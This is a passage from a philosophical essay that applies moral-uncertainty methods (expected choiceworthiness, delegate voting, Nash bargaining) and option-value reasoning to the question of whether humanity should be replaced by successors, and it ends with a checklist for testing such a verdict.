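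She could also rescale each view's scores so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same for every view, which makes each view's influence proportional to her credence in it. Oddly, adding an option that nobody would choose can then change how much the views count against each other. Suppose someone adds Case 1, scored at −1,000 on the total view and −100 on the partial view. Case 3's advantage on the total view becomes 100 out of a range of 1,100, or 0.09, while its disadvantage on the partial view becomes 40 out of 100, or 0.4. Both were 1 before the addition.

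Even if the scores are comparable, very large ones can determine the verdict. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that maximising expected choiceworthiness inherits this problem, which philosophers call fanaticism, from ordinary expected-value reasoning. If the woman had a credence of only 0.001 in the total view but scored Case 3 at a billion on it, that alone would add a million to her sum. A negative utilitarian could point to an equally enormous amount of suffering. Her verdict would then depend on which of the two views gave the larger number, even though she hardly believes either.

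She could ignore very small credences, but any cut-off looks arbitrary. She could also put a ceiling on the scores. A ceiling is reasonable for money, since a second billion is worth less to a person than the first. It is harder to defend for lives, because saving a third person doesn't seem to matter less than saving the first.

### Voting and bargaining

Voting avoids comparing scores. If each view has a delegate whose share of the votes equals the woman's credence in that view, half the votes on Case 3 are against (0.4 + 0.1), a fifth are in favour, and the equivalence theorist's 0.3 abstain. Case 3 loses, and it would lose by the same margin if the total view's score were a billion.

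Counting only votes can also go wrong, because it ignores how bad each option might be. An option with a 51 per cent chance of being slightly wrong is better than one with a 49 per cent chance of being an atrocity, but the vote would favour the second. When there are three or more options, each may lose to another, leaving no clear winner.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, would have the delegates make deals instead. In one of their examples, Jane is about to give away her savings. She is split evenly between the total view and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create people. If each delegate controlled half the money, one would pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the two gifts would cancel out. But both delegates think that mosquito nets for children at risk of malaria are better than nothing. Let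 $f$, $c$ and $m$ be the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. The delegates' scores are

$$10f - 10c + 3m \quad \text{and} \quad -10f + 10c + 3m.$$

Without a deal, each delegate scores 0. If they spend everything on nets, each scores 3. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the largest product of the delegates' gains, here 3 × 3 = 9. If one delegate's scores were all ten times as large, every product would be ten times as large, and the same deal would win. So each delegate needs a scale for her own scores, but the scales don't have to match.

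The woman judging Case 3 can't divide it among ethical views as she could divide money. For such choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each delegate a chance of deciding equal to the credence in the view that delegate represents, and letting the delegates make deals before the draw. Suppose there are two more options. In one, people stop having children and nobody follows them. In the other, humans keep the Earth, successors live elsewhere, and everyone agrees to end factory farming and protect the successors from severe suffering.

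| Option | Total | Partial to humans | Pro-extinctionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans continue alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3 | +100 | −40 | −20 |
| Voluntary end, no successors | −100 | −40 | +20 |
| Coexistence with protections | +80 | −5 | +5 |
| No deal, so they draw lots | +10 | −12 | −2 |

The equivalence delegate scores every option 0, and I assume she would leave things as they are if she won the draw. The last row gives the draw's average score for each of the other three delegates. For the total view, it is 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 10. Coexistence is the only option in the table that all three prefer to the draw, so they can agree on it. The protections matter because the pro-extinctionist would refuse coexistence if it meant more suffering and scored −20 for her.

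If the only choice is between Case 3 and humans continuing alone, the delegates can't make a deal, because whatever one gains the others lose. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider two ways to decide. The woman could draw lots, which would give the total view's delegate a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity. Or she could choose the option most likely to win the draw, which here is humans continuing. They report that one of them finds drawing lots plausible in a case about killing one person to save two, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". For something as final as extinction, I think choosing the most likely winner is clearly better.

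Another problem with bargaining is that the result depends on how a person divides up her choices, as *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) helped to show. Suppose Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing extinction. She is split between the total view and a common-sense view. The delegate for the total view cares far more about the money, and the delegate for the common-sense view cares far more about not killing. If they settle both questions together, they can agree that Jenny will let the two die and give the money to preventing extinction. If they take the questions one at a time, they have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should combine all the choices she is able to make now. This is sensible, but people will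 disagree about what a whole society is able to decide at once.

The woman could also be unsure which method to use, and then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty. She can still see how much the choice of method matters. In the original example, only the expected score favors Case 3 over humans continuing alone, by 2 points on a scale that may not exist. A small doubt about the successors' welfare is enough to remove that advantage.

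### What extinction closes off

If humanity continues, people can still decide to step aside in 2200 or 3000, but nobody can decide to bring it back if it ends in 2100. Someone who is unsure which view is right therefore has a reason to wait, because waiting has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

If the invented scores are comparable, they give a rough idea of how strong the reason to wait is. Suppose people would learn after a hundred years which view was correct, and would then step aside only if it was the total view. Waiting would have an expected score of 0.2 × 100 = 20, compared with 2 for going ahead now. A pro-extinctionist also has some reason to wait, since she might be mistaken, but she will count a hundred more years of suffering against it.

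People can also lose options without going extinct. In Case 5 they can't take back their power, and anyone who creates digital minds with moral status can't simply get rid of them later. Waiting therefore preserves the choice only if people stay able to make it. A century of waiting would not preserve it if machines gradually took over every important decision in that time.

### The cost of waiting

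As Bostrom stresses, people die while others wait for superintelligence, which might save many of them. But replacing humanity doesn't save anyone. Someone can therefore want cures as soon as possible and still leave her descendants to decide whether humanity should be replaced. These aims conflict only if the technology that would bring the cures might also kill or displace everyone.

Progress against ageing would make waiting less risky. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, fifty years of waiting would carry a lower risk of death than ten years does now. Bostrom has also called his person-affecting approach a possible "caucus", or group of delegates, in a moral parliament. On that reading, his figures for acceptable risk would be that group's starting point for negotiation.

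Delay may also waste resources. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay prevents many good lives. He still concludes that a utilitarian should try to make the technology safe rather than fast. Suppose a civilisation could last a billion years, with the same amount of welfare each year. A year's delay would lose a billionth of the total, while a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would be as bad, in expectation, as ten million years of delay. On a person-affecting view, neither loss matters much, except for the harm to people already alive.

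Later generations may not choose more wisely. Mogensen told Qureshi and Wiblin that if people in the early twentieth century had foreseen factory farming, they would probably have judged it wrong. Now people expect cheap meat, and the practice continues despite decades of objections from philosophers such as Peter Singer. Mogensen doubts that a wise AI would do much better at persuading people to give up a practice they had come to depend on. Qureshi added that if an AI argued for AI rights, people could say that of course an AI would think so.

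An option also has value only if people would use it well. In the example above, let $p$ be the chance that later people find the right answer and act on it, and $b$ the chance that they get it exactly backwards, so that they step aside only when they shouldn't. Otherwise they just carry on. Waiting is then worth

$$20p - 18b.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.2, that comes to 6.4, still better than the 2 points for going ahead now. If both are 0.3, it comes to only 0.6. Bostrom similarly argues that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change what they do.

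Some questions may stay unanswered however long people wait. Mogensen imagines someone who looks out of her cabin each morning, sees a distant shape on a mountain and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shapes have always been deer, but one morning it is a robot deer. There may be no answer to whether she was right that day, because she never settled whether "one of those" meant a living deer or anything that looked like one. Mogensen thinks our idea of a painful feeling might be similarly vague, so that there is no fact about whether some machines can feel pain. People who waited for science to settle the matter would then have to decide how to treat those machines without an answer.

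These objections show that waiting has drawbacks and can fail. They give much less support to ending humanity soon, because postponing replacement mostly means losing a benefit that people aren't yet sure exists. The case for waiting is weaker when it means postponing a cure, because people will die in the meantime.

### Checks on a verdict

A careful judge would run these checks before relying on her conclusion:

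- Describe exactly what happens to the people alive at the time, and whether they could refuse.
- Say whether the comparison is with humans flourishing or with the future humans are actually likely to have.
- Drop the word "flourishing" and put in an honest estimate of the chance that the successors have good lives.
- Change each credence and score by a plausible amount, and see whether the verdict changes with it.
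- Try a second method, such as a vote, and treat the verdict as shaky if the two disagree.
- Look for a compromise, such as coexistence, before choosing between extremes.
- Swap places with someone whom the outcome treats differently, and imagine having the opposite taste for change.
- Ask whether a claim that the outcome is good has turned into a claim that somebody may impose it.
- Find out which steps nobody could reverse, and what people could realistically learn before taking them.
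- Name a discovery that would change the verdict, and be suspicious if nothing would.
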